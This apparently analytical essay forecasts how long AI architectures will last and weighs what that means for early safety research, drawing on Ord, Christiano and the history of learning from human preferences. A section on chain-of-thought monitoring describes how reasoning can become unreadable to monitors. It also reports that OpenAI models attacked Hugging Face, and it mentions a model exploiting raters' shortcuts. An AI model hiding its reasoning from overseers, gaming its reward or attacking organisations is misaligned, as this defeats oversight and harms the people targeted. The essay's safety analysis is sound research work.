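At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun put the "shelf life" of language models at three to five years, and said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use them as the central component of an AI system. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next in a scene, instead of every pixel. But the versions his group has built are also large neural networks trained with gradient descent, and many are transformers. So LeCun could be right about language models by 2030 without any change at the two broadest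 levels of design.

Richard Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he criticizes as being about "mimicking people". Part of his case rests on experiments published in 2024, in which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on one new task after another, until they do no better than a shallow network. Their remedy kept gradient descent but modified it by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values.

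Ilya Sutskever complains that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said in November 2025 that current methods would keep improving but would not lead to the kind of system he has in mind. He did not describe which methods would, and his company does not publish its ideas. Both he and LeCun have founded companies to pursue alternatives, so they have a financial interest in others doubting the current approach.

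None of the four has described a system that would end the paradigm. Their forecasts are about network families and training recipes, which have changed before.

The amount of computation attention requires on long texts is a more concrete reason to expect change. Dubach cites a proof by Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues that, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, the computation required for ordinary attention must grow with roughly the square of the text's length, even if an approximate answer will do. Developers can avoid this growth by computing something other than ordinary attention, as DeepSeek does when its network reads only 1,024 merged entries.

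The alternatives also have a limit, because their memory is fixed in size. One of K3's memory matrices holds 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits each, these can store about 262,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes 17 bits, so a single matrix could reproduce at most about 15,400 random tokens, however well it is trained. A model has many such matrices, but their total capacity is still fixed, while ordinary attention keeps an entry for every token. If both limits matter in practice, a mixture of the two kinds of layer is a more natural forecast than either kind alone.

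### "Will not suffice" and "will be replaced"

The best-known survey on this subject is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main scientific societies. It had 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

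Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 per cent may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models in The Decoder's headline. It included no date and nothing about what would come next.

The result does not imply that today's designs will be replaced. Recurrent networks might have been enough for general AI, given enough computing power, but developers dropped them because transformers made better use of the computers available. Language models could also fall short of general AI and still be the best systems available in 2040.

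Someone might be 80 per cent sure that scaling will not suffice, and think that there is a 25 per cent chance of a successor taking over by 2031 if it doesn't. That route to replacement then has a probability of only

0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent.

She agrees with the survey's majority, but her forecast for 2031 may be close to that of someone who expects scaling to succeed.

Adding a missing ability also may not require a new kind of network. The Decoder reports that the AAAI panel found current systems weak at long-term planning, unable to learn continuously and without a proper memory for particular events. Developers might use a database to provide that memory, which would change only the system design. Continuous learning would more likely need a new training recipe, and some researchers think it needs a new kind of network.

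Another of the survey's results is closer to a forecast of design. Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This was a bold opinion in early 2025, because DeepSeek had published R1 two months before the report came out, and R1's only symbolic part was the program that checked its answers during training. R1 did not reason at human level in every field, so it does not refute the majority's view, but the reasoning models that followed were built in much the same way.

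### The Rush and Frankle wager

Rush and Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet on whether the transformer will last. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

Rush took the other side of the bet after preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years. He concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure, and wondered whether the same would be true five years later. Gott's rule gives even odds that a five-year-old design will last another five years. By October 2022 Rush already expected to lose, mostly because of the cost of large training runs. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

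Other people have since put probabilities on the same proposition. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), written by will_aldred and elifland, collects forecasts without betting. By October 2024, 13 people had answered it. The last column of the table shows the probability that Gott's rule would have given at the time, counting the dominance of transformers from 2019.

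| Date | Source | Chance that Frankle wins | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus, 13 forecasters | 72% | 69% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 80% |
| Autumn 2025 | Metaculus, 19 forecasters | 98% | 83% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 90% |

The Metaculus forecasters started close to the rule's estimate and then became more confident than that. They had good reason to, because with about a year left, a successor would have had to be visible already. The Manifold price is harder to explain, because it was well below an estimate based only on the transformer's age. Traders there use play money, and only three more joined in the eight months between the two readings, so perhaps nobody bothered to correct the price.

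Some traders may also have been unsure what the terms mean. One asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported that these count as transformers as long as the experts do. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but only a fellow trader answered. On the podcast, Rush said he would have to discuss diffusion models with Frankle. The greatest difficulty is that the leading models are closed, so Rush and Frankle may have to settle the bet by assuming those models are transformers.

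Frankle will very probably win. He could lose only if a closed model turned out to have a quite different design, or if a hybrid took the lead and both men agreed that hybrids do not count as transformers. But his victory would be little evidence of who understood the field better in 2022. If one person had given transformers a 90 per cent chance then and another had given them 50 per cent, the result would favour the first by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

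### Brooks's "next big thing"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge by 2027, but no earlier than 2023. He added that somebody was already working on it and papers about it were in print.

Brooks (2024) claimed that his prediction had come true. He said that the next big thing was large language models, that it had arrived in 2023, and that the key paper was the transformer paper of 2017. He admitted to some luck with the dates.

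The dates were good, but language models are not beyond deep learning. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes them as built on top of deep networks, with many more layers. In his defence, he had worded the prediction differently in January 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He wrote then that the next big thing would replace deep learning "as the go to hot topic in AI" (quoted in New Savanna, 2022). ChatGPT did replace it as the main topic of discussion, so the prediction came true in that sense, though it has so far failed as a forecast of a new learning paradigm.

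Brooks admits that he foresaw little of the design. He had "no idea it would be LLMs", and at the start of 2023 he thought the next big thing might combine neural networks and symbolic AI. He relied on how often AI's favourite technique changes. A new favourite had always emerged sooner or later, and by his count neural networks had already been the favourite three times. The claim about papers already in print was also safe, since every technique in the lead-time table was in print for at least two years before it became dominant.

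His newer forecast is about the paradigm itself. He points out that today's artificial neurons are close to a model from 1960 and very primitive by the standards of modern neuroscience. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and the largest models need too much memory to run on a phone or a robot. He therefore sees a huge financial incentive to replace the neurons, how they are arranged in networks and how the networks learn. Yet he predicts only "multiple candidates" and no clear winner by 2036, and thinks that displacing the current approaches will take much longer.

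Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* says that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, after which major improvements can come every six months. This view, which he bases on experience of how slowly research matures, is more confident than Gott's rule, which gives the paradigm a 58 per cent chance of lasting ten more years. If he is right, researchers are probably already testing, so far without success, whatever will lead AI in the late 2030s. That would be of limited help to a forecaster, who would still have to pick it out from all the ideas that will never work.

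### When AI systems do the research

The calculations so far have measured time in years. But if new designs come from research, the amount of research may be a better clock, and AI systems that do research could make it run faster. Suppose that total research effort has doubled every three years since 2012. Five more years at that pace would contain more than twice as much research as the previous 14. If today is a random moment by that clock, the paradigm's chance of lasting to 2031 is not 74 per cent but

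(2^(14/3) − 1) / (2^(19/3) − 1) ≈ 31 per cent.

The doubling time is invented, and automated research could shorten it, which would lower the result. But more research brings a new paradigm sooner only if some of it is aimed at finding one. Research effort also grew quickly between 2012 and 2026, and most of it went into improving the existing paradigm.

Ord made a similar distinction when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2026. AI might reach very advanced levels through what he calls hill climbing, making small changes to the current structure and keeping whatever helps. Current models may be able to do that. Or progress might depend on rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the original idea behind neural networks. He thinks AI systems have yet to show they can produce such ideas.

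Automated searches for better designs have mostly improved known designs in small steps. In 2019 Google researchers found the Evolved Transformer through an evolutionary search that started from the ordinary transformer and stayed close to it. A later Google search produced Primer, whose gains came mostly from two small changes, one of which was squaring the output of each ReLU unit. In July 2025 a Chinese team reported that its AI agents had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 new forms of linear attention that beat the human designs they were compared with. But the agents began from a known design and worked with small models, and gains found in small models often disappear in larger ones.

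AutoML-Zero, also from Google, had much more freedom. In 2020 it started with only basic mathematical operations and evolved programs that learned. It rediscovered a small neural network trained by gradient descent, an impressive result that researchers had already known about for decades.

On this evidence, automated research will first speed up changes of component, which were already the hardest to foresee. An agent can propose a thousand variants in a day, but a company still has to train large models to find out which ones work, and its computing power limits how many it can test. If AI systems start to produce ideas as important as the transformer, forecasters will have little evidence to work from, because nothing in the record since 2012 came about that way. They would probably also get less warning than the two or three years that past techniques gave them, because the same systems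 could help turn a persuasive result into a product faster.

### Changes that outsiders cannot see

Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built GPT-1 on it within a year. A company that made an equally valuable discovery today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.

Such secrets can be short-lived. DeepSeek published a comparable method four months after o1 came out, but most of the ideas behind reasoning models were already in print. A new network family whose main idea had never appeared in a paper would be harder for rivals to reconstruct, and they would learn little from using the product. They might notice an unusually low price for processing very long texts, but a better chip, a sparser form of attention or a company's willingness to lose money could also explain that. Employees who move between laboratories are a more likely source of information, though rivals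 would learn from them sooner than the public would.

Ord told Wiblin that he could not completely rule out that transformative AI already existed in secret, though he thought it unlikely. A new architecture would be much easier to hide than transformative AI, because everything it did might also be possible with a better transformer.

Secrecy also affects the estimate based on the transformer's age. The evidence for its seven years of dominance comes from open models and from what closed laboratories have chosen to disclose. If one of those laboratories secretly abandoned the transformer in 2025, an outsider who calculates a 58 per cent chance of five more years of dominance would not know that it had already ended at the frontier.

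## Whether stability has raised the value of early safety research

If AI designs last longer than people used to expect, safety research that assumes a particular design should be a better investment than it was. How much better depends on why early research loses value, and changes in AI design are only one reason.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that something else mattered more. He writes that nobody could blame her for not knowing the future, but that she left herself exposed to bad luck and would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. The table lists the reasons he gives.

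| Cause of the loss | Example | Does it depend on the design of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong risk | Some other danger turns out to be more urgent than AI | No |
| Wrong approach | The research concerns a part of AI that turns out not to matter, or policy work would have achieved more | Partly |
| Others would have done it | Mainstream AI researchers solve the problem for their own reasons | Partly |
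| Better tools later | New software makes the same work much easier | Hardly |

Ord did not say how much each cause contributes, but invented numbers show how they combine. Suppose that the researcher has a 70 per cent chance of working on the right risk, a 50 per cent chance of taking the right approach and a 60 per cent chance of doing something that others would not have done, and that later tools will double what an hour of work achieves. Her early work is then worth

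0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

of the same work done later, which is close to Ord's tenth. If AI designs became so predictable that her chance of taking the right approach rose to 80 per cent, the total would rise only to 0.17.

Stability can make one of the causes worse. When safety researchers study the kind of system that companies sell, the companies have their own reasons to fix its faults. If that lowered the 60 per cent to 40 per cent, the total would fall back to 0.11.

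Ord did see reasons for some early research. It can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for a subject and give a movement a shared focus. Some problems also need a long series of steps that have to happen one after another, though he was least sure about this reason. But he thought that using labour to attract more people and money, or to choose a better direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value. On those figures, an hour of such work was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research.

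### Christiano's bound

Paul Christiano argued nearly the opposite in November 2016, shortly before he joined OpenAI full-time. He saw a more than 10 per cent chance that developers would build what he called *prosaic AGI*, human-level AI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe concretely how AGI might work, could easily have given the same group of methods a 10 to 20 per cent chance. If asked to assume that no new ideas would be necessary, that person could have given them 20 to 40 per cent. Christiano made the 1990 estimates after AlexNet and AlphaGo, so hindsight may have raised them.

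He mainly argued that safety researchers did not yet need the missing details, because their proposals for making an AI pursue what people want were too vague to turn into code, whatever kind of network the AI used. Having the finished AI might let researchers work "several times more efficiently", but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing the answer.

He also put a limit on what ignorance of the design could cost. Suppose that an hour of research on a particular design is worth V if developers end up using that design, and nothing if they don't. A researcher who has to guess will choose the likeliest design, which has probability p, so her hour has an expected value of pV. If somebody told her the right design in advance, the hour would be worth V. Knowing the design therefore multiplies the value of her work by at most

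V / pV = 1 / p.

With p at 20 per cent, the factor is five, which is a foresight discount of 80 per cent. This is the worst case, because research on the wrong design is rarely worthless. If it keeps a fifth of its value, the factor falls to

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8.

One reader objected that a whole field would spread its effort over several designs. If 5 per cent of the effort goes to a design with a 5 per cent chance of being adopted, and that design is adopted, knowing in advance would have allowed 20 times as much relevant work. Christiano answered that his limit applies to the expected value of the next hour of work. Somebody who is unlucky can lose far more than the limit.

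The effective value of p may also be higher than a plain forecast suggests. Christiano guessed that an hour of safety work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Prosaic AGI is also likelier in that case, since there is less time for new ideas. Suppose that AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving that soon, and that it will be prosaic with a probability of 50 per cent if it does and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 18 per cent. But if early arrival counts ten times as much, the weighted chance is

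(0.2 × 10 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) ≈ 39 per cent,

and the limit falls from 5.6 to 2.6.

Ord and Christiano were fairly close on the size of the discount. A chance of just over 10 per cent limits the loss to just under tenfold, and Ord's tenth includes causes unrelated to design. They disagreed more about what to do. Christiano thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of current research on the problem, while Ord wanted most specific research to wait.

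Some researchers at MIRI rejected Christiano's programme because they doubted that anyone could make prosaic AGI safe, however stable its design. Yudkowsky expected a network trained on people's judgements to match them in most cases but depart from them strangely in others, and he doubted that more computing power would fix this. Christiano hoped that developers could keep retraining a system on the cases it got wrong and leave a very wide margin around anything irreversible. If Yudkowsky is right, stable designs make such research more relevant but no more likely to succeed. Christiano replied that strong evidence of impossibility would be valuable, because it would show that developers had to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

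### Designs on nobody's list

The limit of 1/p assumes that researchers can work on the likeliest design. Suppose a forecaster gives 45 per cent to "a method nobody has published" and 20 per cent to neural networks, the known method she thinks likeliest. Nobody can study an unpublished method, so the limit is 1 / 0.20, or 5, rather than 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2.

A forecaster who leaves no room for unknown methods makes a worse mistake. She might list five designs, give each a 20 per cent chance and conclude that not knowing the right design divides the value of her work on any one of them by at most five. If there is really only a 10 per cent chance that the right design is on her list, each of the five deserves about 2 per cent, and she should divide by about 50.

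Christiano wrote his essay seven months before the transformer paper, when every list of candidate designs included the right learning paradigm but none included transformers. He expected the details most likely to matter to be large-scale choices of architecture, and thought there were few options. This was a good defence of research that needed only a large trained network, though it would have been a poor defence of research on how LSTMs store information.

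### The discount at each level

The same reasoning applies to work that begins today, with the chance that a design survives in place of p. If a feature of today's systems lasts until the research is needed with probability s, and the research keeps a share k of its value if it doesn't, the expected share is

s + (1 − s)k.

In the table, s comes from the rule that uses a thing's age to estimate how long it will last. The time horizon is 2031 for the first three columns of results and 2038 for the last.

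| Research tied to | k = 0 | k = 1/5 | k = 1/2 | k = 1/5, to 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learning paradigm | 74% | 79% | 87% | 63% |
| The transformer | 58% | 67% | 79% | 49% |
| Reasoning training | 29% | 43% | 64% | 31% |

If research keeps a fifth of its value after a change, the foresight discount over five years is 21 per cent for work tied to the paradigm and 57 per cent for work tied to reasoning training. None of these figures is close to Ord's 90 per cent, but they leave out his other causes.

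The value of k also probably differs between levels. If something else replaced neural networks, a method for reading their contents would be nearly useless. If developers only replaced reinforcement learning with another way of training the same networks, much of the research on reasoning models would still apply. With k at 5 per cent for the paradigm and 50 per cent for reasoning training, the figures in the two rows become 75 and 64 per cent. The narrower work still loses more, but the gap is much smaller than when both rows use the same k.

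The survival figures matter at least as much. If the paradigm's age is measured in research effort instead of years, and effort doubles every three years, its chance of lasting until 2031 falls to 31 per cent. Research tied to the paradigm would then keep only 45 per cent of its value, about the same share as the table lists for work on reasoning training.

### Learning from human preferences

The best-known early safety research that carried over to later systems is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which appeared in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a score for it.

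They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and if the numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For example, totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn a high predicted reward, while people kept comparing new clips.

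With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

None of these agents used language. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

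| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Two short clips | Four pieces of text |
| Starting point | An untrained agent | A pretrained transformer |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | PPO |
| Number of comparisons | 700 to 5,500 | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Extra term in the reward | None for staying close to an earlier model | A penalty for drifting from the pretrained model |

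The penalty was the main new part. For a text y written in reply to x, the total reward became

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the pretrained model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helped to keep the text coherent, because a model that chases a high score alone can drift into nonsense that the reward model happens to like. People preferred the resulting text in the chosen style to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. The summaries were less impressive, since the model mostly copied whole sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that it was exploiting shortcuts the raters took.

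OpenAI used the same basic method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that made the method's commercial value obvious. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

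The method survived a move from games to language, a new network family and a new training recipe. Its central idea had already been through greater changes. Christiano and colleagues write that they followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, which assumed that the reward depended on features chosen by hand. The formula for the comparisons comes from a 1952 statistics paper. Research of this kind requires only that the system's behaviour can change in response to a score and that people can judge the results.

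The design still affected when the method became useful. Christiano later said that he and Alec Radford tried it on LSTM language models in mid-2017, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018.

Early research can also carry over to later systems without being valuable. Christiano thinks someone would have developed the method eventually, which is one of Ord's causes of loss. He defends the early work mainly because researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study the harder problems well. Critics say the method made language models more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous ones. If they are right, doing the work early did harm, and stability made the harm greater. The method is also a favourable example, because people remember it for having lasted.

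### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, and safety researchers can have people or other models search that text for signs of bad intentions. This method, called chain-of-thought monitoring, depends on a recent part of the training recipe.

Researchers knew that the ability to monitor how AI systems think might not last. A mid-2025 paper co-written by Pachocki called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

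Part of Astra's design had changed too. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes it as a *looped transformer*. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once before it produces the next piece of text. A looped one sends the token through the same block of layers several times:

x becomes F(x), then F(F(x)), then F(F(F(x))), and so on.

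A block of four layers that runs six times does as many steps as 24 separate layers, with the parameters of four. According to Kahn, studies have found that networks that reuse layers this way can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation. But each round passes lists of numbers to the next, so any reasoning that happens there leaves no text to read.

Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If he is right, the difficulty comes from the abilities models gain in training and would also have appeared in an ordinary transformer. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might use loops more heavily. In September, outsiders could not determine how much the loops mattered because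 OpenAI had not yet published the further architectural details it had promised.

On either account, the calculation by level overstates the value of this kind of research. Astra is still a transformer, and developers still use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so neither level has changed by the tests used here. Yet monitoring has become less dependable. Developers keep reasoning training because it improves their models' scores. Readable text is a by-product, and a cheaper or more capable model may produce less of it. A safety researcher should therefore ask how long the property she relies on will last, and whether developers would keep it if a model without it were cheaper or more capable.

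The work still has value. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Ord treats research as preparation for one distant threat, but research on existing systems can also be useful in the meantime.

People can also decide to keep a property of a design. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's interview with Wiblin, lists among his views that "we should just ban unmonitorable chain-of-thought today". An effective ban would make existing research on monitoring more valuable, because developers would have to keep chain-of-thought monitorable even if that stopped being useful to them.

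### Less time left

The foresight discount has also shrunk because many people now expect powerful AI sooner. In 2014, Ord concluded from Müller and Bostrom's poll that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years away. Researchers therefore don't have to see as far ahead, even if designs change as quickly as before.

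The survival rule, with k set to one fifth, can separate the two effects for work tied to the learning paradigm. Deep learning had been a dominant paradigm for about two years in 2014 and has been one for 14 years now.

| Age of the paradigm | 30 years until the research is needed | 12 years until the research is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 31% |
| 14 years | 45% | 63% |

The share of its value that early safety research keeps has risen from 25 to 63 per cent. Stability accounts for 20 to 32 points of the rise and the shorter wait for 6 to 18, depending on which change is counted first. The split depends heavily on the rule, which gives a two-year-old paradigm only a 6 per cent chance of lasting another 30 years. As a method, neural networks were much older than two years, and someone who already trusted them in 2014 would have discounted the research less at the start and seen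 its value rise less since.

A single arrival date also leaves out much of the uncertainty, since Ord's 80 per cent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Research that starts now and assumes today's paradigm would keep 86 per cent of its value if transformative AI came in 3 years, 63 per cent in 12 and 30 per cent in 100, so its value depends largely on early arrival. Ord still thinks nine years would probably bring major changes in the core technologies of AI, and he advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to the world as it is today.

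Having less time also reduces the value of alternatives to specific research, such as building a movement. If a movement grows by 10 per cent a year, one recruit becomes about 17 people in 30 years but only 3 in 12. Ord's figures implied a hundredfold advantage for movement building in 2014. That advantage must be much smaller now if his median is right, though founding a field or training students could still be very valuable if AI takes longer.

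### Cheaper research later

Ord mentioned tools that people would build later, and AI systems that do research may be the most important of them. Suppose that by the 2030s they let a safety researcher get five times as much done in an hour. Early work that keeps 63 per cent of its value after the foresight discount is then worth

0.63 / 5 ≈ 0.13

of the same hour spent later, which is about an eighth. The designs have become easier to foresee, and early research is still worth little more than Ord thought.

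This figure compares work now with work later, so it matters most to people who can choose between them, such as a donor who could save her money until the 2030s. It is less useful for judging whether the early work is worth doing at all. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in 2027, people may need to know about it before 2035, even if an AI system could find it in an afternoon by then.

Research costs will not all fall at the same rate, since computing power will still limit large experiments. Some research also has to come before the cheap AI labour, because people cannot safely hand over safety research to AI systems until they can tell whether those systems are doing it honestly.
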